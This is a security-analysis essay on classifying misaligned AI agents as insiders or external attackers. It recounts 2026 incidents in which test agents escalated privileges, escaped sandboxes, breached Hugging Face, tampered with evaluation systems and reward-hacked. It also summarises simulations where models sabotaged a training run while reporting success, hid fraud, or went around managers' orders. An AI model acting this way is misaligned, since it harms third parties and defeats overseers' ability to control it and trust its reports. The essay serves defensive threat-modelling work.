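# Misaligned AI as an insider threat or an external attacker: how to classify it and what follows

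## What insiders, external attackers and misaligned AI are

In security work, an insider is someone with legitimate access to what an organisation wants to protect, and an external attacker is someone without that access, who must break in. Suppose an analyst at a drug company, whose job is to read the trial results kept in its records room, copies the files one evening and sells them to a competitor. A burglar who broke in through a window and stole the same files would do the company the same damage. But the locks and alarms might stop the burglar, and they can't stop the analyst, who has a key. The burglary is also easier to notice, because it leaves a broken window, while the analyst appears only to have worked late.

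Security staff use "insider" and "external attacker" as templates for an adversary. Each comes with assumptions about the adversary's access and motive, how many adversaries there are, and which defences work. Companies now give AI systems passwords and tools, so the people who write threat models (accounts of who might harm a system, and how) have to decide which template fits an AI system that does harm. The choice depends partly on how the terms are defined, and official bodies disagree on the definitions.

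### Insiders and insider risk

The US government's definition of an insider threat comes from a national policy of November 2012. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011) reprint it with the 2011 executive order that created the task force. The policy defines an insider as any person with authorised access to a US government resource, whether people, buildings, information, equipment or networks. The insider threat is the threat that such a person will use that access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm the security of the United States. The harm need not be intentional, so the policy covers both a spy and an official whom a stranger tricks into opening a door. It does not cover fraud against a private company unless the fraud also harms national security.

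The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises American companies and public bodies, defines insiders more broadly. Its *Defining Insider Threats* counts anyone who has *or had* authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. A former engineer who remembers how the alarm works is therefore still an insider. The threat can be to any organisation, and it can come from carelessness alone. CISA distinguishes negligence, such as letting a stranger follow you through a secure door when you know the rules forbid it, from accidents, such as mistyping an address and emailing a confidential document to a competitor. It also lists people who act out of greed or grievance, people who collude with an outsider, and contractors or vendors with partial access.

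Definitions of insiders used to depend more on motive. Carnegie Mellon University (2006), in a study with the US Secret Service, counted only current or former employees and contractors who had "intentionally exceeded or misused" their access. By 2020, Carnegie Mellon University's *Insider Threat or Insider Risk* defined insider threat to include access used "either maliciously or unintentionally".

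Britain made the same change in one step. Until 2023 its National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) defined an insider as "a person who exploits" legitimate access for unauthorised purposes, or who intends to. Since May 2023 it has counted anyone with authorised access to an organisation's resources, or with knowledge of them, as an insider, even if the access or knowledge dates from the past. NPSA gave several reasons for the change. Its research indicated that people with legitimate access could also do harm unintentionally. A quick literature review found that most definitions were based on access and did not mention exploitation or malice. The old term had also blurred the difference between everyone who has access and the few who become dangerous. NPSA now defines an insider threat as an insider, or group of insiders, who intends to cause harm or is likely to, and insider risk as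 the likelihood and impact of harm from what insiders do or fail to do.

Paul Martin, who works on protective security, and Sarah Mercer, who works on AI, object in *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) that under the new British definition "literally everyone is an 'insider'". They keep the narrower sense. An organisation trusts a person with access to things it values, such as data, infrastructure or its reputation. That person becomes an insider by betraying the trust, which means exploiting the access, or intending to, in ways that could cause harm. Martin and Mercer then replace "person" with "entity", so that the definition also covers AI. They had already made this substitution in January 2025 in *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary for RUSI, a London defence institute.

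Who counts as an insider depends on the definition. A clerk who works honestly for thirty years is an insider under the NPSA, CISA and US task force definitions, but not under Martin and Mercer's. A clerk who emails the payroll to the wrong address falls within the scope of an insider threat programme under the American definitions, although on a plain reading he has betrayed nobody. A former clerk who sells what he remembers is an insider under the CISA and NPSA definitions, but may not be under the US policy, which refers to a person "with authorized access".

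For AI systems, the access test is more practical than the betrayal test. A security team can find out what an AI system is able to reach before anything has gone wrong, without deciding whether a program can betray anyone. That question is hard, and Martin and Mercer themselves doubt that today's models intend to deceive in the way people do. Their word "entity" is still worth keeping, because most official policies mention only persons. It also has a precedent in computer engineering. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, defined authorisation as an approval granted to a "system entity", a term wide enough to include programs. The IT Law Wiki, a secondary source, quotes a technical definition of an insider as an authorised entity that uses resources "in a way not approved by those who granted the authorization".

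The official bodies' access test and Martin and Mercer's wider noun together give workable definitions. An insider is an entity that an organisation has given access to things the organisation values. An insider threat is an insider that uses this access to do harm. Insider risk is the risk of harm, intended or not, from trusting someone or something with access.

Policy documents use these terms inconsistently. The U.S. Department of Commerce defines insider risk almost exactly as the national policy defines insider threat. NPSA's *Role Based Protective Security Risk Assessment Guidance* defines a threat as the intent and capability of a hostile actor, which would exclude a careless employee. INSA (2015), an American association of intelligence agencies and contractors, found that most existing definitions left out some aspect of the problem and, by many accounts, hindered insider threat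 programmes.

### External attackers

The definition of an outsider has caused less argument. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an *outside(r) threat* as "an unauthorized entity outside the security domain" that could harm an information system by destroying, disclosing or altering data or by making the system unavailable. A security domain is, roughly, the set of systems under one security policy. An external attacker is therefore an adversary with no authorised access, who must cross the boundary of what an organisation controls before doing harm. The glossary's entry for *insider threat* repeats the national policy's phrase "her/his authorized access", so it describes the insider as a person, while the outsider can be any unauthorised entity.

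According to Martin and Mercer, insiders are better placed than outsiders to do harm because the organisation trusts them, they have legitimate access to valuable assets, they understand the organisation and its security, and they may have authority over other people. An outsider has to steal or build a substitute for each of these. In their view, insiders can do the most harm when a capable outsider, such as a foreign intelligence service, has recruited them and directs them.

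### Misaligned AI and the access it holds

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) defines AI misalignment as a situation in which a model's goals, and therefore its actions, deviate from what its developers or deployers intended. (The memorandum is from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and the AI Policy Network.) A "goal" can be the outcome towards which the system's actions steadily tend, and need not involve anything like human desire. A model can do harm without being misaligned, for example by leaking a document by mistake or by faithfully carrying out a criminal's instructions.

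Martin and Mercer describe an experiment in which a language model, acting as a stock trader, received an inside tip. It traded on the tip although its instructions indicated that the management disapproved of insider trading, and its reports to its manager left out the real reason for the trade. They think the result can be explained without human-like deceit. In their account, the model had the objective of making money and did not infer, as most employees would, that a trader who wants to keep his job does what the management says. The behaviour is misalignment under the definition above, whether or not it involved such deceit. Pistillo and colleagues list other behaviour that researchers have observed, including blackmail, sabotage and attempts by a model to copy itself elsewhere. They caution that these results come from controlled, adversarial tests and do not establish that models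 will behave this way in ordinary use.

A model that only answers questions can do limited damage by itself. An AI agent is a model connected to tools that let it take actions over many steps, such as searching files, sending messages and running programs. A coding agent in a software company can often read and change the company's source code, run commands on a developer's computer and use any passwords stored on it, while a new employee might wait weeks for that much access.

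Internal deployment is a company's use of a model it built in its own work, for instance to write code or run experiments. The company also holds the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so stealing the weights is different from stealing a document. A stolen copy may run where the developer's safety measures do not apply, which specialists call a rogue deployment. Developers often confine agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program's actions from reaching other systems.

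### What a threat classification is for

Classifying adversaries is useful at each stage of security work, starting with identifying threat scenarios. An assessor considering a burglar asks how he could get in, while one considering an insider such as the analyst asks what he can already reach and who would notice. These questions would usually lead to different scenarios. For insiders, Martin and Mercer list fraud, blackmail, sabotage, leaking, espionage and physical violence, and they hold that an AI insider could in principle do or facilitate any of these.

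The label also affects which offices handle the threat. The 2012 policy requires each American agency to name a senior official to run its insider threat programme. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) advises agencies to build the programme around the offices that hold information on employees' background and conduct, which are security, counterintelligence, human resources, the inspector general, law enforcement and information technology. Lawyers and officials responsible for privacy and whistleblower protection also take part. An AI agent has no personnel file or disciplinary record, so perhaps only the technical offices would know anything about it.

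The choice of defences also depends on the label. An organisation defends against outsiders by strengthening its boundary. For insiders, Martin and Mercer's RUSI commentary divides the measures into those taken before someone is trusted, such as vetting; those taken afterwards, such as continuous monitoring; and foundations such as governance. Under the US policy, agencies monitor what users do on classified networks, review foreign travel and finances, use polygraph results where these apply, train colleagues to report suspicious behaviour, and have staff sign an acknowledgement that the monitoring may be used as evidence against them in court. Monitoring can be applied to an AI agent fairly easily, but polygraphs and the threat of prosecution cannot.

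NPSA's guidance ranks risks by likelihood and impact together, and classifying a misaligned AI as an insider or an external attacker changes the likelihood. The estimate for an external attacker has to include the chance of getting in. An insider already has access, so that chance is one. If an assessor believes that one intrusion in fifty succeeds, and wrongly classifies an AI agent that already has access as an external attacker, the likelihood estimate for that agent will be fifty times too low, even if the assessor judges its behaviour correctly.

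Official practice has not settled how to classify AI agents. CISA revised its *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* on 9 September 2026, and the new material on AI concerns AI that people use to manipulate or deceive, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*. The revision does not assess AI systems as possible insiders. In the trade outlet SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), several security executives say this leaves a gap, and Rex Booth of the identity-management company SailPoint extends the word "insider" to "machine accounts or AI agents operating within the enterprise". SailPoint sells products for managing such accounts, so Booth has a commercial interest in this view, but Pistillo and colleagues, whose interests differ, find the same gap in government programmes.

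An assessor therefore has to decide whether an AI system that an organisation has itself deployed fits the insider or the external attacker template, because the wrong choice can lead to the wrong defences. A company that treats its coding agent as an external attacker will spend its money on keeping intruders out of its network, although the agent already works inside it with a developer's passwords. A company that treats a stolen copy of the model as an insider may rely on monitoring its own network and withdrawing the copy's access, although the copy runs on computers that the company can neither see nor switch off.

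## Deciding whose boundary counts, and at what moment

The analyst who sells the trial results is an insider at the drug company but an outsider at the competitor's offices. If the drug company dismissed him and took back his key, his status there would change too. A classification therefore has to name the agent, the owner of the systems in question, and the time, so "the coding agent is an insider" is incomplete.

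A system's owner is whoever controls it and can grant or withdraw access to it. The owner may be neither the company that built the model nor the company that runs the agent. For people, assessors can usually leave the owner and the time unstated, because employees seldom break into another firm during working hours. An AI agent might break into another firm during a task while the same program keeps running on its developer's computers.

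It helps to list, for each owner, what the owner has granted the agent and what the agent can actually reach. Neither list includes things open to everyone, such as a company's home page, because letting people read them involves no particular trust. An agent with any grants is an insider towards that owner. An agent with no grants is an external attacker if it reaches the owner's systems or tries to. An insider that can reach more than the owner has granted has also crossed an internal boundary, such as the one between ordinary users and administrators.

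### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well two models could find and exploit flaws in software when agents running on them broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, ran in sandboxes without internet access, but the agents could fetch software packages from a store on OpenAI's internal network. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to customers. The other was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and it accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' records.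 OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of a model for the analysis.

OpenAI's own account, a technical report of 26 August, begins well before July. On 12 May, an agent in a training run could not reach a file it needed, so it left a note in the package store asking others to upload it. The next day, other agents found such notes and added their own. OpenAI had given the agents a shared credential (a password or its equivalent) to fetch packages, and they used it to turn the store into a message board without exploiting any flaw. These agents were clearly insiders with respect to OpenAI, because it had given them access to the store for one purpose and they used it for another.

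Some agents were already outsiders at Hugging Face that month. On 13 May an agent in an experiment for which OpenAI had allowed web access used a Hugging Face user's credential that somebody had left exposed on the public internet. On 26 May agents used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. The credentials worked, but Hugging Face had issued them to its users, who had not lent them to anyone. Access through a working credential belongs on the list of grants only if the owner gave the credential to that agent, because otherwise anyone using a stolen credential would count as an insider.

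On 26 June agents obtained administrator rights over the package store, which OpenAI had not granted them. They kept these rights until 4 July, when their heavy use of the store made it unavailable. The agents were still insiders in relation to OpenAI, because they had started from a credential it issued and were running on its computers, but they had crossed an internal boundary. On 5 July OpenAI took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It rebuilt the store, stopped giving the shared credential to new agents, and on 7 July resumed its cybersecurity tests.

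On 8 July agents in the new tests reached the public internet, which OpenAI had meant to block. That evening one of them started a new message board. On 10 July an agent found working credentials belonging to Hugging Face users and posted them to the board. OpenAI counts 14 of them. Wijk and colleagues found that by 13 July about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 of those agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

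On 11 July agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, the live machines that run its service. By 13 July they had run their own code on 41 production workers (servers that process datasets) and taken full control of at least one production machine. They had also read production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single worker to administrative access to several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Hugging Face later said that the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed to be related to such tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

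Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, but agents kept attacking OpenAI itself. On 19 July they gained administrator rights over part of its cloud infrastructure. They could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from OpenAI's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

| Stage (2026) | Access and effects | Towards OpenAI | Towards Hugging Face |
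|---|---|---|---|
| May | Agents use OpenAI's shared credential to leave each other messages; a few use exposed credentials of Hugging Face users | Insider, using a grant for an unapproved purpose | External attacker for the few; no relation for the rest |
| 26 June to 4 July | Agents hold administrator rights over the internal package store, which then fails | Insider past an internal boundary | No known contact |
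| 8 to 10 July | Agents reach the internet and collect credentials of Hugging Face users | Insider outside the limits OpenAI set | External attacker, not yet in production systems |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents run code on 41 production workers and download four private repositories | Insider outside the limits OpenAI set | External attacker inside production systems |
| 19 July | Agents hold administrator rights over part of OpenAI's cloud | Insider past further internal boundaries | External attacker, shut out since 13 July |

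The same acts have two correct classifications in the row for 11 to 13 July. OpenAI's security staff had to find an insider that their own company had started and could stop, while Hugging Face's staff faced an intruder operating from computers they did not control. Advice written for one team would have been of little use to the other.

The table could have had more columns. In early July agents also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. They were external attackers to both the customer and Modal, but they breached only the customer, because the weakness was in the customer's code and Modal's own infrastructure was untouched, according to a statement in Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). An assessor at Modal would have been wrong to record a breach of the platform,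 and an assessor at the customer would have been wrong to rely on Modal's assurance. In an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) counted four accounts on four other services that the agents had used in the incident, including two that they only read from.

"Agent" can be as ambiguous as "owner". OpenAI started tens of thousands of runs of the test, each of them an agent, and only some joined the attack. At least one that came across it called it malicious and stayed out. An investigator can classify each run afterwards, but an assessor cannot tell beforehand which runs will join, so it makes more sense to classify all runs with the same grant together. Access also spread between runs, because once one agent had posted the credentials it found to the board, others could use them without searching for any. A check of a run's access on 9 July could therefore have been out of date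 a day later. OpenAI's computers ran the models throughout, which matters for whether to call these agents a rogue deployment.

### How the two companies classified it at the time

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, when nobody at the company knew where the attack came from. The company wrote that an autonomous AI agent system had driven the intrusion from end to end, and that this matched the "agentic attacker" the industry had been forecasting. It did not know which model the attacker had used, but supposed it was either a commercial model whose restrictions someone had bypassed or a freely downloadable one without restrictions. It reported the incident to law enforcement.

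The supposition was wrong, since the models were running inside their own developer's research systems. The classification was still correct, even after the source became known, because Hugging Face had granted these agents no access. An organisation that finds an intruder can treat it as an external attacker before knowing the source. Attribution does affect who can stop the attack, since from 20 July a company could switch the agents off.

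OpenAI was slower to recognise its own role. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Alerts on 19 July led it to investigate a test run, and on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials in its own response. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models had driven the incident. Its discovery came nine days after the agents first entered the production systems.

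In the statement of 21 July OpenAI described an "unprecedented cyber incident" that had occurred during an internal evaluation. Its technical report compares the agents' behaviour to coordinated attacks by traditional threat actors, which is the external picture, but most of the remedies in it concern OpenAI's own research environment: tighter isolation, more monitoring and a faster way to stop a test. These are measures against an agent one already hosts. (Whether OpenAI's side of the case was a plain containment failure is a question for the external attacker template.)

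OpenAI is a Hugging Face customer. If the agents had used an account that Hugging Face had issued to OpenAI, they would have been closer to a contractor's staff, whom CISA counts among insiders. But the credentials that OpenAI describes belonged to other people.

### What the agents were after

Accounts of the models' motive differ somewhat. On 21 July OpenAI wrote that all the evidence suggested the models were "hyperfocused" on finding a solution for ExploitGym, and that they broke into Hugging Face to get the test's answers. Its August report attributes this to reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task as designed. Many of the tasks seem to have been impossible. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Hugging Face's investigators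 also thought the agents wanted the test materials, according to IBTimes UK.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents went into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and less to steal answers. They report that the agents already had a way to produce the correct answers. But the agents' written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read their records and fail anyone who had obtained an answer improperly, and they were looking for a way past that check. OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have just submitted the answers.

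The figures behind this conclusion are less reliable than they look. The investigators had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the peak of recruitment. It marked 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, so most agents had both reasons. Asked to pick one main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully, and they used GPT-5.6 Sol for their analysis, a model that had taken part in the attack. The ranking of the two motives is therefore unsettled, but according to all the accounts, the agents were trying to pass a test.

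The agents' status as insiders or outsiders to each company depends on their access, whichever motive they had. Motive does help an assessor guess whose systems agents will target next. An agent looking for answers will go wherever answers may be stored. An agent trying to reach the scorer has as much reason to attack the company that runs the test as an outside company, and from 9 July some agents did tamper with OpenAI's own evaluation systems to complete their tasks.

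The agents also knew roughly where the boundary was. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Task instructions are part of the list of grants, and they can exclude an owner's systems as clearly as a missing password does. Wijk and colleagues found that agents' ethical doubts rarely limited what they did, and that no agent tried to alert a human.

### Other incidents in 2026

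Axios reported that, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real-world systems during testing before release. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, counted five known cases across OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In all of them, as in the Hugging Face incident, the agents were insiders at the company running the test and external attackers at the organisation they reached.

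The company disclosures don't show how often agents do this. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, according to Cross. The models were probably Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) names in an account of unauthorised actions during security evaluations.

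*OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (YAC News, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent read non-public files and wrote files to an internal government server in Australia, and that the government began a forensic investigation. Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* reports that four Australian public bodies were among the organisations notified. It also mentions Services Australia and the Medicare health scheme, which that agency runs. Each body needs its own entry, because an agent that loaded public pages at one and internal files at another is an external attacker only at the second.

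The case of a German wiki is harder to classify. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reports that the agents were using it as a message board and that OpenAI stayed quiet about it for weeks. Anyone may edit an open wiki. Its owner had given these agents no particular access, and they broke nothing to get in, so they fit neither the insider nor the external attacker category. The nearest human equivalent is probably a spammer. Fortune (2026) described similar traffic on a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. It also described agents querying FBI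 crime data with one user's access key, which is closer to an intrusion, though a mild one, because almost anyone could have obtained a key.

In the Gemini case, the agents' position relative to Trajectory Labs's boundary changed during the experiment. In October 2026 Trajectory Labs, a research company, asked agents to find the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and repeatedly told them never to give up. According to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, about 40 agents then probed the live website of Epoch AI, the institute that owns the benchmark, for administrators' credentials and internal records. Trajectory Labs moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, but some agents recognised the copy and went back to the real one. They had first used a connection that Trajectory Labs had left open to them, but after the move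 they were evading a limit it had set. Towards Epoch AI they were external attackers throughout. Epoch AI opened a message channel for them, through which they sent 487 messages in three hours, but letting them write to the staff hardly amounted to trusting them. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Epoch AI could not confirm.

| Incident | Towards the organisation running the agents | Towards the outside owner |
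|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests | Insider outside its test environment | External attacker that got in |
| Meta's test | Insider outside its test environment | External attacker that got in |
| UK AISI's 122 runs | Insider under test | External attacker in 10 runs |
| Australian government server | Insider at OpenAI | External attacker that got in |
| German wiki | Insider at OpenAI, using web access in an unintended way | Neither: abuse of access open to everyone |
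| Gemini agents, October | Insider, then insider evading a new limit | External attacker; attempts only |

### Disclosures since August

By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about what it calls "misaligned agent activity" (TechSpot, *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*, 2026). It is searching about 50 petabytes of data for further cases, and the Hugging Face incident is still the most severe it has found (CNA, *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*). Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 26 September that tens of thousands of security incidents were under investigation at OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere.

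These totals are not a count of external attacks, because the notices cover agents that went too far on an organisation's website during training or testing, which could mean anything from theft to a flood of requests. In one case Fortune reported, agents loaded a university's page tens of thousands of times. A notice matters to the classification mainly because it tells the organisation about an agent it may never have heard of, so that the organisation can check what the agent reached.

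California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK, the state alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told investigators of more than 80. IBTimes UK adds that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. No court has tested the allegations. If they are true, most of these incidents were missing from the public record, so the cases in the table may not be typical.

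### What tests say about ordinary use

Most of these agents were being tested, some with the usual safeguards deliberately removed. OpenAI ran ExploitGym without the filters that block dangerous cybersecurity work in its products, to measure the models' maximum capability. It also left out the products' standing instructions and automatic review. After the incident, it repeated the test with the product's instructions and software around the model, and the tendency to attack systems outside the task fell more than a hundredfold. This result is preliminary and comes from the company that gains most from it, but the direction is plausible. Impossible tasks and orders never to give up will also produce more break-ins than ordinary office work. AISI's 8% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a customer's coding agent will attack a third party.

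Test conditions do not explain every incident, though. The May message board grew out of training runs in which agents needed missing files, and nobody had asked those agents to hack anything. California's complaint describes another training run, on 20 September, in which an agent left its sandbox and reached an outside chatbot after OpenAI had tightened its security. The same classification applies in tests and in ordinary use, because it depends on who granted what access, but the tests cannot establish how likely such incidents are in ordinary use.

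### When to reclassify

The classification should therefore be reopened, separately for each owner, whenever either list changes. The list of grants changes when an owner issues, widens, narrows or revokes access, or when the instructions for a task change. The list of what the agent can reach changes when there is evidence that it holds a credential nobody gave it, has gained rights it should not have, or has found a route to a new owner's systems. A new owner needs a new entry, even if nothing has happened on its systems yet.

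If OpenAI had followed this rule in 2026, it would have treated its agents as possible external attackers on other companies from May. Around 26 May one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. This was evidence of a route to every organisation online, more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face's production systems. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to a test using the package store to move around the network. The staff on call advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. On 5 July investigators found that the agents had gained administrator rights, yet the tests resumed two days later. Each finding showed that the agents could reach more than they had been given access to. Classifying them as possible external attackers would have given OpenAI a reason to warn other companies, or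 at least to keep the tests closed for longer.

The rule would not have been enough by itself. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp what the message board meant, so one team's observations did not change another team's decisions. Whoever keeps the lists therefore has to receive the alerts. A full review at every change would also overwhelm the staff, because tens of thousands of agents are running and many of them probe their surroundings. Classifying agents by shared grant reduces the number of entries, and ranking the triggers by severity reduces it further. OpenAI now plans a similar system, with triggers that include attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between runs, and circumvention of another company's security. It expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

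Moving an agent back to a milder classification needs more evidence than moving it to a graver one. OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials on 5 July and rebuilt the store, but agents found another way out on 8 July. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found secret keys left by earlier agents and used them to regain administrator rights. Revoking a credential immediately reduces the access an agent has been granted, but what the agent can reach shrinks only when someone has found and removed what the agents left behind. Until then, the graver classification should stand and should cover any other agent that can reach the same place.

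## Checking an AI agent against the insider template

An AI agent is an insider to any organisation that has granted it access. But security staff who use the insider template also expect an insider to know the organisation well, to do harm that looks like ordinary work, and to be betraying someone's trust. Measures against human insiders rely on these assumptions, so an assessor reusing those measures for an agent should check whether each assumption holds.

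Of the insider template's assumptions, the one about access fits AI agents best. Organisations deliberately give agents access, and often broad access. Martin and Mercer point out that companies choose AI systems over people partly because the systems process far more data far faster, so large-scale access is a normal part of using them.

An employee learns about an organisation over years and keeps that knowledge after leaving. An agent usually starts a task knowing little about the organisation, then reads whatever files and messages it can reach, so removing its access also removes most of its knowledge. The exception is a model that a developer has fine-tuned, or trained further, on the organisation's own data. According to Pistillo and colleagues, this has reportedly happened with data from the US Department of War. What a model learns this way is in its weights, so every copy has it,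 and closing an account does not remove it.

Agents can do harm that looks like ordinary work, at least in simulations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes a simulation in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the research agent of a fictional AI team. The team planned a training run that would remove a model's internal representations of introspection. In the scripted history, the agent had objected twice, and the project lead had then restricted its posting rights. The agent still had permission to edit the team's files, and used it to make the run do nothing. It then reported that the run had "COMPLETED successfully", and the logs looked normal. The agent admitted the change only when the lead asked whether the run had used the approved settings.

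Of the template's assumptions, betrayal fits AI agents worst, because an agent can do serious harm while obeying the person instructing it. In another of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, a founder who was closing his company gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a series of small jobs. The model sent 11 investors a figure that the company's lawyer had not approved. It drafted a reply to a suspicious investor that left out a $35,000 payment to the founder, and it deleted the line recording the payment. It refused only when the founder asked it to rewrite the board minutes. The researchers call this harmful compliance and distinguish it from misalignment. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) notes that most earlier studies tested whether agents would act against a company's legitimate interests. It instead tested cases where the company's interests conflict with the law, and found agents that covered up fraud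 and violent crime. An insider programme that looks only for disloyalty would miss agents like these.

### The two-part test in a government deployment

Pistillo and colleagues reduce the official American definitions to two elements. An insider has authorised access to information, networks, people or other critical resources, and takes actions that can damage national security, intentionally or not.

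GenAI.mil, the Department of War's AI platform, is a good test case. It has more than 1.3 million users, and the Marine Corps has made it its standard AI platform. Personnel can build their own agents on it, and these agents are authorised to work at Impact Level 5, which covers the department's most sensitive unclassified data. Other AI models run on the department's classified networks, at Levels 6 and 7. Suppose a supply officer builds a GenAI.mil agent to summarise contractors' reports. The agent meets the first element as soon as it starts work, because the department has formally authorised such agents to handle the data.

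The second element is harder to establish, since nobody has shown that this agent will do harm. Pistillo and colleagues take behaviour that researchers have seen in tests and match it to the categories in official guidance. If a model blackmailed someone with classified material or secretly reported it to outsiders, that could count as a leak. Tampering with a task could count as sabotage or a cyber threat, and a model copying its own weights elsewhere could count as theft. The guidance also covers mistakes, and calls an accidental disclosure a spill.

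Because mistakes count, almost any agent with access could meet the second element. The test therefore shows which agents belong in an insider risk programme, but it cannot distinguish a misaligned agent from one that only makes mistakes. An assessor needs evidence about the model's behaviour to do that.

Most American insider programmes would not cover the supply officer's agent, because the policies behind them refer to persons. Pistillo and colleagues cite section 951 of the 2017 defence authorisation act and a Defense Department instruction, and note that the security manual for government contractors defines an insider as "personnel". They argue that AI models may therefore pose a higher risk than staff, whom working programmes already cover. This is plausible, but they don't estimate either risk.

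Replacing "person" with "entity" would be easy, but deciding what the programme should then do with an agent would be harder. Pistillo and colleagues recommend adversarially testing models in the setting where they will work, monitoring them continuously to report and block harmful actions, and adding controls that still work if a model gets past both. They also want rules on what behaviour disqualifies a model from access and who withdraws that access.

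They call the insider risk from AI "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. That is a fair description of the harm, because a leaked file does the same damage whoever leaked it. But it overstates the similarity in prevention, since their own minimum list for AI does not include discipline or prosecution.

### Martin and Mercer's nine variables

Martin and Mercer compare human and AI insiders in more detail. They take six characteristics from case histories of human insiders: intentionality, external influence, covertness, timing, access and competence. They also add vulnerability, physicality and accountability. They think most of these make sense for AI, although the underlying mechanisms differ. Some of the verdicts in the table are not theirs.

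| Variable | Does it carry over to AI? | What an assessor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Intentionality | Partly | Whether the model's reasoning mentions the harm before it acts |
| External influence | Yes | Who can put text in front of the agent or change its instructions |
| Covertness | Yes | Whether the agent's reports match independent logs |
| Timing | Yes, including the period before shutdown | Behaviour in tests before deployment, after each change and near retirement |
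| Access | Yes | Grants, and what the agent can actually reach |
| Competence | Yes | Test results for the exact version in use |
| Vulnerability | Yes, by other mechanisms | How easily pressure or false claims change its behaviour |
| Physicality | Partly | Machines and people that act on its output |
| Accountability | No | Which named person answers for the agent |

The insider template's treatment of access applies to AI agents almost unchanged. Employees tend to accumulate access because nobody cancels their old rights when they change jobs, and some insiders deliberately obtain more. Martin and Mercer expected that an AI insider might persuade a systems manager to widen its access. The OpenAI agents that took over the package store in June 2026 did not need to persuade anyone, but Lynch and colleagues found something similar in a simulation. Claude Opus 4.5, playing an assistant at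 Anthropic, believed that the company was about to publish a misleading safety result. Its managers told it to drop the matter, and the system blocked its emails to outside auditors. Claude then gave the evidence to a hesitant junior researcher and helped her word a question to researchers at other companies, which she posted. An agent can therefore act through its colleagues as well as through its own access.

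Competence is easier to measure in a model than in a person, but a vendor's change to the model can make the measurement outdated overnight. Models are also vulnerable to manipulation, although they have no debts or affairs to exploit. Martin and Mercer cite research suggesting that training a model to follow instructions closely makes it easier to manipulate. External influence also applies to AI agents, since an outsider can turn one against its organization much as a foreign intelligence service recruits an employee.

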